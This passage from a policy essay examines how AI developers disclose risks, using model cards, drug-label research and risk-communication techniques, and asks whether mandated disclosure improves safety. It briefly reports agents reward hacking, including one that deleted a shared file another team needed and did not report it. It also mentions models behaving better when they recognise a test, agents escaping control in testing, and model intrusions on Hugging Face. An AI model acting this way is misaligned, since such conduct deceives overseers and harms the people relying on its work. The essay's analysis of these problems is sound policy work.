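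The researchers drew eight requirements from these discussions. A card should cover the system's data, models, benefits, risks with the precautions against them, and who is responsible for the system. It should also use accessible language, work in print and on screen, and suit readers from different cultures.

The top of the finished card gives the system's name and purpose, who runs it, whom it affects, and a coloured bar with its risk level under the EU's AI Act. The middle lists the benefits and pairs the risks with precautions, with checkboxes for the groups each one concerns. It also shows which data the system uses and how accurate its models are. The bottom gives ways to report a problem, the company's registered address and its certificates. A QR code links to the full report.

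The first version of the card kept its phrases to about 8 to 11 words and scored at grade 11 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which suits readers aged 16 or 17. American health organisations usually recommend grades 6 to 8 for patient information, so the card may still be difficult for many adults.

The researchers then tested the card on 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public who resembled the population in age, sex and race. Each participant wrote two emails of 50 to 250 words for or against an AI system, one using a card and one using a full report. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee. Members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system, either to thank them or to ask them to remove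 it. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document its writer had used.

| Group | Email quality with the report | Email quality with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
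| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The effect on quality was large. Scores improved by about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary) for developers, 1.2 for compliance experts and 0.9 for the public. Members of the public with a card outscored both groups of professionals with a report. The card also cut the average time by 17% for the public, 21% for developers and 25% for compliance experts. But individual times varied so much that these reductions were only 0.2 to 0.4 of a standard deviation.

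The study's main weakness is that it measured how well people argued and never tested whether they understood the facts. To get full marks, an email had to use varied arguments about topics such as risks, precautions, data and benefits, which are also the main sections of the card. A participant could therefore score well by going through the card section by section without understanding much of it. Another weakness is that the same team designed the card, wrote the report it was compared with and marked the emails.

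Supermarket systems are also much easier to summarise than a frontier model, which may have thousands of uses. Some participants found the card too simple, and one developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". The results are good evidence that a card helps people take part in a decision, but weaker evidence that it helps them make a better one.

Bogucka and colleagues also summarise an earlier comparison of short and long model cards by Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues. Non-experts rated the long cards as harder to understand, but the short cards made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Both results come from readers' own ratings, not from a test. Readers should trust a model only as much as it deserves, so the drop in trust is not in itself a reason to publish the longer card. A short card is useful if it makes readers more cautious about an unreliable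 model.

### Drug facts, privacy labels and lay summaries

Medical researchers have tested short formats more thoroughly. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a table comparing outcomes for people who did and did not take a drug. Some participants saw real drug advertisements with the usual technical summary, while others saw the same advertisements with the box instead.

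The first trial gave 231 participants information about two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. Of the readers who had the box, 70% recognised this, compared with 8% of those who had the usual summary. When asked which drug they would take, 68% of readers with the box chose the better one, compared with 31% of those without it. In the second trial, 72% of readers with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk of illness, compared with 9% of those without it, most of whom overestimated the benefit.

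Only about half of the people the researchers approached took part, so the figures may not apply to the whole public. But the differences are very large, and the heartburn trial measured decisions as well as knowledge. AI developers would struggle to copy the box exactly, because they seldom have trials comparing people who used a model with people who did not.

Privacy labels have a more mixed record. In a study with 764 participants, Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues (2010) found that people looked up facts faster and more accurately in a standard table than in an ordinary privacy policy. App stores later introduced labels that developers fill in themselves. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with their developers' privacy policies. Nearly 80% had discrepancies, and 16 of the apps received Mozilla's lowest grade. Mozilla did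 not examine what the apps did with people's data, so the labels could have been wrong in other ways. An inaccurate label that is easy to understand can mislead more people than an obscure policy, so someone outside the company needs to check it.

The EU requires lay summaries in parts of medicine. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, a trial's sponsor normally has a year after the trial ends to publish a summary that laypeople can understand. The summary must cover ten topics, including the trial's results, the side effects and who took part. Makers of implants and other high-risk medical devices must also publish a summary of safety and performance, with a section for patients where relevant. Neither law sets a minimum comprehension score, though the EU's rules on medicine leaflets come close to setting one.

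### Writing techniques and the evidence for them

A percentage can confuse readers when it is unclear what it is a percentage of. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that a drug carried a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. Many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. They understood better when the psychiatrist said that three to five of every ten patients had a problem.

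Counts also show when two percentages describe the same events. In a Medicare pilot that Nonalgorithmic describes, AI tools in Texas approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. If reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, then out of every 100 requests, they approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. A critic could say that humans reversed 58% of those decisions, and a supporter could say that humans changed only 22% of outcomes. "Out of 100 requests, the AI approved 62 and people approved another 22" gives readers the counts behind both percentages.

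The evidence for presenting risks as counts rather than percentages is weaker than many guides suggest. Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that counts help people who are less comfortable with numbers, but in Woloshin and Schwartz's 2011 trial of 2,944 adults, readers understood simple percentages slightly better. A developer can print both, as in "8 of every 100 attempts (8%)". It also helps to use the same total throughout, because many readers will otherwise think that 1 in 200 is a bigger risk than 1 in 25.

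Stating absolute risks matters more than choosing between counts and percentages. In 1995 British authorities warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The warning was accurate, but it left out the absolute risk that women needed to make a decision, which had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) link the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

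A comparison helps readers judge whether a figure is high, if both figures come from the same test. Regulators should choose the comparison in advance, because a company can nearly always find a worse product to compare with its own.

Developers may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in experiments that numerical ranges lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty lowered it more. A report should also explain whether a figure is probably too high or too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, says that its automated monitor may miss some cheating by models, so the rates it measures are lower bounds. A lay summary could express such a rate as "at least 8 of every 100".

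Reports should rate severity and likelihood separately. "Moderate risk" can describe a model that often makes spelling mistakes, or one with a tiny chance of helping to kill thousands of people, and readers would want to respond to these very differently. Reports should also give likelihoods as numbers, because words can mislead. In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect is one with a chance of between 1% and 10%. When Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) told patients that constipation was a "common" side effect of their medicine, the patients put the chance at 34% on average, while those who saw a number put it at 8%.

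*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, rates 79% of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many times people used agents without trouble, so the figures give a rough idea of how bad reported incidents are, but not of how likely an incident is.

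Developers can also arrange a report in layers, with a label for people in a hurry, a page for anyone making a decision and the full document for specialists. The top layer has to make sense on its own because many people will read only that. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues found that readers of layered privacy policies answered questions faster but less accurately than readers of ordinary ones.

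Writers who use these techniques still need to try a text on real readers. Engineers who use the word "agent" every day may not realise that a newcomer will picture a person who works for the company. Ten people reading a draft aloud and explaining each paragraph would probably reveal the misunderstanding in an afternoon.

### One finding in three versions

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a "Reward Hacking" score of 8.0%, defined as "Share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios." Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that appears to complete a task but breaks its rules or defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage.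 It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The shortest useful version is a plain statement:

> In tests, AI agents running on Gemini 4 Neon cheated in about 8 of every 100 attempts at a task. Cheating means taking a shortcut that breaks the rules or defeats the purpose of the task.

From this statement, a manager who gives the agent 50 similar tasks a week can expect it to cheat on about four. But the statement omits that 8% is an average across 25 scenarios. An agent that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8%, and so would one that cheated 8% of the time in each. The first agent might be a serious problem for the manager or none, depending on whether the tasks resemble those two scenarios.

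A one-page summary has room to explain this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did Gray Swan test? | How often AI agents cheat. An agent is a computer program that carries out tasks by itself. Gray Swan gave 20 AI models tasks in 25 situations. |
| What counts as cheating? | Taking a shortcut that breaks the rules or defeats the purpose of the task. One agent was asked to free up space and deleted a file that other people needed. |
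| How often did Gemini 4 Neon cheat? | In about 8 of every 100 attempts (8%). |
| How do other models compare? | The best cheated in about 1 of every 100 attempts and the worst in about 63. |
| How much harm could it do? | The score does not show this. It counts small and serious cheats alike. |
| Will it cheat this often for me? | Perhaps not. It may cheat often on some tasks and never on others. |
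| What can I do? | Check finished work and keep copies of your files. Do not let the agent delete, buy or send anything without your approval. |
| Where can I find out more? | Gray Swan's website explains the tests and lists the results. |

This version still omits the results for each scenario, which a software company choosing between models would want. It also lacks a numerical range. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which implies at least 125 attempts. With 125 independent attempts, a result of 8% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 14%. The range would be narrower with more attempts, but wider if attempts at the same scenario tended to give similar results.

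A label could fit on the screen where a customer chooses a model:

| Gemini 4 Neon | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|
| How often | 8 in 100 attempts |
| Other models | 1 to 63 in 100 |
| How harmful | Not measured |
| Tester | Gray Swan |

A customer can compare several labels in seconds, but this label does not explain what cheating is or which tasks it affects. Someone who only wants help writing letters might reject the model over a fault that would never matter to them. The line on harm needs to stay even though it contains no result, because readers could take its absence to mean that cheating is harmless.

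The choice of comparison would make a great difference. Google could truthfully print that Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its own Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%, while OpenAI could truthfully print that Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.8%. Comparing Neon with the full range of tested models is fairer to both companies.

### Whether simple labels mislead, alarm or reassure falsely

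The history of "light" cigarettes supports critics of simple labels. A label has room for only a few measurements, so companies have a reason to improve those and neglect everything else, while customers assume a good score means the product is safe. Cigarette manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, so the machines that measured tar drew in more air and recorded lower figures. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply, and took in much more tar than the figures suggested. The United States banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild" from 2010.

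AI tests have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would get a better label than it should. This is a good reason not to treat a label as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to prefer long reports, since a system card based on the same tests would contain the same error. The page behind the label can at least include a warning that the model may behave worse in real use.

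Labels can also alarm people unnecessarily, particularly if they give relative risks or list every conceivable harm. Since the 1980s, California has required warnings about chemicals linked to cancer, and they now appear in so many places that many people ignore them. People would be less likely to ignore a label with three or four measured failures than a page of things that "may" happen.

False reassurance is the harder problem for catastrophic risks. Nobody can give a meaningful count out of 100 for the chance that a model will help somebody release a pathogen. A label would need a guess or a word such as "low", and either would look more certain than the evidence allows. A short paragraph is better because the company can use it to explain that testers could not rule out serious help to a novice, which safeguards it added, and who has tried to defeat them. Labels seem best suited to failures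 that happen often enough for testers to count.

### A comprehension test that a law could enforce

None of the disclosure rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to test their public risk reports on ordinary readers. A law that required only "plain language" would be hard to enforce, because a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a paragraph was plain.

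The EU's medicine rules are a better model. A manufacturer must consult patients about the leaflet in the packet, and usually does so by testing it. The European Commission's guidance considers a test successful if 90% of participants can find a piece of information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, and in practice at least 16 of 20 must answer each question correctly.

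A legislature could adapt this for large frontier developers as follows:

- The developer publishes a plain-language summary of no more than 600 words with each transparency report.
- An independent organisation tests the summary on 200 adults without technical training, including people with limited reading skills.
- The regulator writes the questions, which cover the main risks, their likelihood and severity, what remains uncertain and what a reader can do.
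- At least 80% of participants must answer each question correctly.
- The developer publishes the results, and repeats the test after any material change to the summary.

For the page about Gemini 4 Neon, the questions might be:

1. In about how many of 100 test attempts did the agent cheat?
2. Which of these three actions would count as cheating?
3. Does the score show how much harm the cheating did?
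4. Could the agent cheat more often than this on your own tasks?
5. What should you do before you rely on its work?

The third and fourth questions would identify readers whom the report had falsely reassured, and the fifth would test whether readers could act on what they had read.

The larger sample would make the test much harder to pass by luck. If only 65% of the public understood a particular point, a summary would still have about a 12% chance of getting at least 16 correct answers out of 20, but its chance of getting at least 160 out of 200 would be close to zero. The larger test would not cost much more. At the rate Bogucka and colleagues paid, about $12 an hour, paying 200 people for half an hour each would cost $1,200. Recruitment and supervision would add to that, but a large frontier developer could easily afford it.

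A failed test should not stop a release, because that would turn a disclosure rule into a form of licensing. The developer could publish the failed summary with its scores and have 30 days to produce one that passes before daily fines begin. It would still choose its own words, which should help the state defend the rule if the developer challenged it as compelled speech.

Companies would look for ways around the rule. They could leave the most alarming result out of the summary, since readers could still score perfectly without it. The auditor who checks the full report should therefore check the summary against it, and the ban on misleading statements should cover both. Companies might also coach readers by printing the likely answers in large type, but with questions like these, that would be welcome.

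## Whether mandatory disclosure makes developers act more safely

A developer can publish an accurate and readable report on a dangerous model and then change nothing about the model. Supporters of compulsory disclosure usually expect it to change how companies behave. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. Developers know things about the risks of their models that other people do not.
2. They will not reveal enough of this voluntarily.
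3. Somebody outside the company can understand the information and use it.
4. That person's reaction costs the developer something.
5. The developer responds by reducing the risk.

If any of these claims is false, disclosure will not make models safer in this way. Disclosure could still help more slowly, if legislators learn from the reports and write better rules.

### What only developers know

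Companies in other industries have known about serious risks long before the public did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of oil companies. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the industry's trade association published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its own task force that climate change could stop the world economy from growing.

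AI developers similarly know more than outsiders about failed tests, near misses and models used only internally. The gap is smaller for released models because other people can test them too, as Gray Swan does when it measures how often agents cheat. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of independent verification complains that oversight relies almost entirely on what developers choose to share. That seems too strong for models on public sale, but it is close to true for unreleased models.

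### Why developers might stay silent

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies might reveal what they know even when no law requires it. Suppose three developers sell models, and buyers can't tell which is safer. If they could, they would pay 90 for the safest model, 60 for the next and 30 for the least safe. If no developer discloses how safe its model is, buyers pay the average, 60, for any of them.

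The developer of the safest model can earn more by publishing its test results and charging 90. Buyers then know that a silent developer's model is worth either 60 or 30, so they pay 45. The developer of the middle model can now earn more by publishing too and charging 60. Buyers can then work out that the last model is worth 30, even though its developer has published nothing.

This works only if publishing is free, buyers can check what they read, and they treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose disclosure costs each developer 20. The best developer still publishes, because 90 − 20 = 70 is more than the 60 it would get by staying silent. The middle developer stays silent, because it gets 45 that way and would keep only 60 − 20 = 40 if it published. Buyers therefore pay 45 for each of the two undisclosed models, which is less than the middle developer's model is worth and more than the worst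 developer's is.

A disclosure law would correct those prices, but the two silent developers would spend 40 in total to move 15 from one of them to the other. A better reason for the law is that it could make the models safer. Suppose the worst developer could spend 10 to make its model as safe as the middle one. Without a law, it would have to spend another 20 to prove the improvement, which would leave it with 60 − 30 = 30 instead of the 45 it keeps by staying silent. If it has to publish anyway, the improvement raises what it keeps from 10 to 30, so it makes the improvement.

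Even then, the law costs buyers and developers 20 more than they gain from it. The improved model is worth an extra 30, but improving it costs 10 and the additional reports cost 40. In this example, the law is worthwhile only if the safer model also prevents more than 20 in harm to other people.

The theory also fails most clearly when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A software company might pay 90 for a model that writes excellent code even if the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the people in danger are not the ones paying. The developer then gains little by publishing a reassuring test result and loses little by withholding an alarming one. Most of the catastrophic risks in the American state laws are risks to people other than the buyer.

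Evidence from other markets suggests that people are not suspicious enough when sellers don't disclose information. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the change, nearly all the low-fat dressings had labels, while many of the fattier ones did not. Afterwards, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so shoppers had apparently not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found a similar lack of suspicion in laboratory experiments.

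AI developers have not revealed everything. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers scored an average of 47% for transparency about risks, 31% for their precautions and 15% for the effects of their models after release. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the times it lost control of agents in testing. But companies do sometimes volunteer bad news, particularly once a rival has done so. Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models after the attack on Hugging Face.

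Mandatory disclosure does not fully solve the problem if companies can dispute what they must disclose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two cases from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident that involved RubyGems, a service for sharing software. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June break-in at a health portal run by Australia's government. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be partly to blame.

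### Who reacts, and what it costs

Very few ordinary users will read a risk report, however well written. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

A report can have an effect even if only a few specialists read it. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published promises with its system cards, and journalists then reported the comparison to a much larger audience. A bank can pay someone to compare models using these reports before it buys access to one, and an insurer could use them to set its prices.

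It is less certain whether these readers can make unsafe conduct expensive. Suppose another round of tests would delay a release by a month and cost a developer $40 million in sales. The maximum fine for a first violation of SB 53 is $1 million. If the developer never promised to run those tests and truthfully reports that it skipped them, it may not have violated the law at all.

Pressure to act more safely would therefore have to come mainly from customers, investors, and officials enforcing other laws. Customers will probably react to a report that a model leaks their data, but they have less reason to leave over a danger to strangers. Investors may care about that danger if they expect lawsuits or stricter laws. Officials can use a company's disclosures as evidence under other statutes, with larger consequences than a fine for faulty disclosure. That possibility gives developers a reason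 to be safer, but also to disclose as little as possible.

### When it pays not to look

A developer worried about what tests might reveal can choose not to run them. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) showed that a duty to disclose can leave the public with less information, because it gives companies less reason to test.

Suppose a developer earns 10 from a model with no known hazard and 2 if it has to disclose one. Testing has a 30% chance of finding a hazard. The developer's expected earnings if it tests are:

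0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

If the developer does not test, it has no hazard to disclose and earns 10. Under voluntary disclosure, it could test, withhold bad results and still earn 10, so it would have no reason to avoid the test. Under mandatory disclosure, it earns 2.4 more by not testing than by testing.

Suspicious buyers would remove this advantage if they paid less than 7.6 for an untested model. The developer would then do better to test, assuming the test is free. A law requiring the test would also remove the advantage, because every developer would then expect 7.6.

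Being able to fix a hazard makes testing more attractive, but it may not be enough to make a developer test. If the developer could remove any hazard it found for 3, a bad result would leave it with 7 instead of 2, and testing would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1. That is still slightly less than the 10 it would expect from not testing. Suppose, however, that courts would make the developer pay 10 for the harm done by a hazard it had failed to look for. There is a 30% chance that such a hazard exists, so not testing would be worth only 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7, and the developer would test the model and repair any hazard it found.

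This objection is stronger against some laws than others. The EU Code requires companies to test for their main systemic risks, so a signatory cannot simply choose not to look for them. American state laws mostly let large developers decide which tests to promise, then hold them to those promises. A company worried about what a test might show could leave it out of its framework.

Frontier developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what a model can do to sell it, and outsiders may embarrass them by finding a flaw after release. These reasons are fairly strong for coding errors, which annoy customers, but weaker for biological weapons, since a developer can sell an excellent chatbot without finding out whether it could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure.

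### Restaurants, mines and chemical plants

Governments have required companies to disclose many other kinds of risk. The Ash Center at Harvard traces the idea to the 1930s, when the United States made public companies disclose financial risks after investors lost money in the Depression. It also notes that carmakers must post safety ratings on new cars. Some of these laws have existed long enough for researchers to study their effects.

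For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the favourite example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grades, usually A, B or C, to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants with an A gained customers. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of the state, and Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

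Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. This removes most of the evidence that the grades prevented illness. The higher inspection scores are weak evidence, because inspectors can become more generous when a grade matters. Ho reported in 2012 that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A.

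The evidence from mines is better. In 2010 Congress required mining companies that file reports with the US securities regulator to include their safety records. The records were already on a government website, so the law mainly made them more visible to investors and directors. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by these companies with other mines, before and after the change. Relative to the other mines, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that companies gave up some productivity to improve safety.

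The comparison is imperfect because an explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia a few months before the law passed may have frightened large listed companies more than small private ones. But government inspectors issued the citations for both groups, so a change in how companies described themselves could not explain the fall in citations.

Disclosure can also make companies act more safely when their customers cannot leave. From 1998, American water suppliers had to give their customers yearly reports listing any violations of drinking-water rules. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 systems in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. As a result of the requirement, the larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every household, reduced their violations by 30% to 44% and serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Few households could switch to another supplier,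 so the suppliers were probably reacting to complaints or political pressure. This is encouraging for AI because many of the people at risk are not customers.

Toxic-release reporting has a longer but more disputed record. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, Congress required American factories to report how much of certain chemicals they released each year. James Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the first public report, in 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it was published. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

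Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. The whole decline cannot be attributed to the law, because other pollution rules became stricter over the same period and every large factory had to report, which left no obvious comparison group. Some of the reported decline also did not reflect a real drop in releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show a matching improvement. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold.

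Brookings mentions a similar worry that companies may stay just under SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue to avoid its duties. Few leading developers could do this and still compete to build better models, but a company near a threshold might stay below it.

Companies can improve a published number in harmful ways. New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart bypass patients. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that hospitals and surgeons responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. An AI developer could similarly improve its reported results by choosing easier tests or training a model to do well on the published ones.

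The mine and water studies give the best reason to expect disclosure to change conduct, but those companies had to publish violations of existing rules, and officials could check the violations. AI developers mostly report the results of tests they chose, measured against limits they also chose. Requiring them to publish a regulator's findings prominently would be closer to the cases that worked.

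### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that mandatory disclosure seldom achieves its aims, whether it covers mortgages, medical consent or privacy. People do not want to study every decision, and many cannot understand the documents when they try. Complete documents are too long to read. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others, so even a good one gets little attention.

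Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators keep using mandatory disclosure because it looks like action, costs the government very little and offends hardly anyone. Lawmakers can therefore adopt it in place of a rule that would have worked better.

Much of this criticism concerns ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, so it has less force against a report written for officials. A safety engineer at a state agency can spend a week studying a document that a customer would close after a minute. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman (2014) add that disclosure can change how the disclosing companies behave, even if it does little for consumers. For example, a manager who has to publish an injury rate may examine it carefully for the first time.

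Illinois uses this internal effect to some extent. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and must report those concerns to the company's officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A quarterly report might have been too slow to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but regular reporting to senior staff makes it harder for a warning like the one in May to stay with one team.

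The worry that disclosure rules might displace better ones is harder to answer. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 and that the law traded away safety and liability provisions. Bommasani and colleagues describe an older example. The first American cigarette warning, in 1966, was a single line saying smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, and they opposed a South Dakota proposal to put a skull and crossbones on every packet.

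Still, this is an objection to stopping at disclosure. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. SB 53 also did not end the debate, since Newsom ordered new safety plans less than a year after it took effect.

### What developers have changed since SB 53

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of SB 53 on safety. Such a study would be difficult because the law has applied only since January 2026, and the few companies with the heaviest duties all became subject to them at once. Their models also changed greatly during the year, and the EU gained the power to fine them. California will not publish its first totals of incident reports until 2027.

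OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote new frameworks to meet their legal duties, but these frameworks are not evidence that either company acts more safely. If Gallagher is right that Anthropic's framework was thinner than its voluntary policy, a legal duty may even lead a company to promise less, at least in the document that a court could enforce.

OpenAI later made more substantial changes, strengthening its safeguards and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack influenced these changes more than SB 53 did. According to Pho, the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. The prospect of future reports may also have influenced OpenAI, but there is no public evidence of that.

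In August OpenAI also said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company may sincerely want stricter rules and also want its competitors to have to follow them, but asking for a new law does not itself change how the company tests or releases models.

Internal records would be much better evidence. A researcher could count how often a company delayed a release, added a safeguard or ran a new test because of an assessment it had to summarise. If these counts rose after the company became subject to the law, and no recent accident explained the increase, the case for disclosure would be considerably stronger. The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 will be able to see some of these records, and the state could ask them to publish the counts.

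### Disclosure as a first step

The best case for starting with disclosure is that a duty to report produces evidence while governments are still deciding what else to do. This case does not depend on all five links in the chain. Bommasani and colleagues propose gathering evidence this way to ease the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. Officials can use the evidence when they buy AI systems, write new rules, and decide which companies to investigate.

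A mistake at this stage is also relatively easy to correct. The legislature can delete a required table that proves useless, but a company that has rebuilt its products around a bad technical standard may have wasted years of work. John Bailey also favours starting with transparency, and writes in his report for the American Enterprise Institute that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes SB 53 partly because the law avoids rigid technical rules in a field that still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour.

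The International Center for Law & Economics recommends applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while gathering evidence, because waiting keeps the "option value" of acting later with better information. This argument seems to support disclosure more than oppose it, because waiting is valuable only if better information arrives, and developers hold much of the information governments need.

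Bommasani and colleagues, who support mandatory disclosure, call transparency "necessary but insufficient" for consumers to make informed decisions, and acknowledge that its effects are diffuse and hard to measure. They also concede that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society the way a driver can put on a seat belt. The Reason Foundation warns that quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

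The seat belt shows how slow a cautious approach can be. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, but the United States didn't require seat belts in all new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to decide on AI. A first step makes most sense if it comes with a date for deciding on the next one. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions but sets no deadline for the legislature to decide whether the reports have made anyone safer.

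### A duty of care

Critics who want more than disclosure can cite Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53 and remarked that it "does a little, not enough" (quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). *Against AI Half Measures*, a legal paper on earlier federal policy, similarly treats reports on the training of powerful models as a starting point and a bare minimum.

Supporters of a duty of care mainly argue that disclosure leaves the decision to release a model with the company that profits from it. A developer can discover that its model endangers people who don't use it, report the danger accurately, and release the model anyway without losing customers. Under a duty of care, a court could consider whether the release was reasonable. The duty would also cover companies that avoid testing, because a careful developer would have tested for dangers.

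Senate negotiators proposed something like this in September 2026. According to Stan, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model's release, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. The senators had not yet published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

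A developer could meet a requirement to design a model "with the goal" of preventing a disaster and still take poor precautions. If the final bill required reasonable care, a court could examine the quality of the precautions as well as the company's intentions.

A duty of care deters a company too little when the possible harm far exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would refuse to pay $1 billion for a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would save society $5 billion in expected harm. A power to block the release can still work in such cases.

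Opponents say a general duty is too vague to follow, as businesses said of Colorado's law on discrimination. This objection has some force for frontier models, because a court would need to know what counts as a reasonable test for loss of control, and experts have not yet agreed on one. Judges could still recognise clearer failures, such as ignoring a warning from the company's own staff.

Detailed minimum standards would also address the complaint about vagueness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to set binding standards for what counts as adequate, update them on a fixed schedule and penalise companies that fall short. Developers would know better what they had to do, but officials would have to keep up with the technology, and companies might do only the minimum.

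Disclosure would still be necessary under a duty of care, because a court deciding whether a developer was careful would want to see its test results and incident reports. But the duty would also make those documents riskier for developers to write, so a law that combined it with disclosure would need to require specific tests and records. Otherwise some companies would follow the logic of Polinsky and Shavell's model and decide not to look for risks.

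### The cost of complying in many states

Industry groups have objected most strongly to state laws that differ from one another. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single federal law that overrides the states, and says experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had also warned that very different state laws could create such a patchwork.

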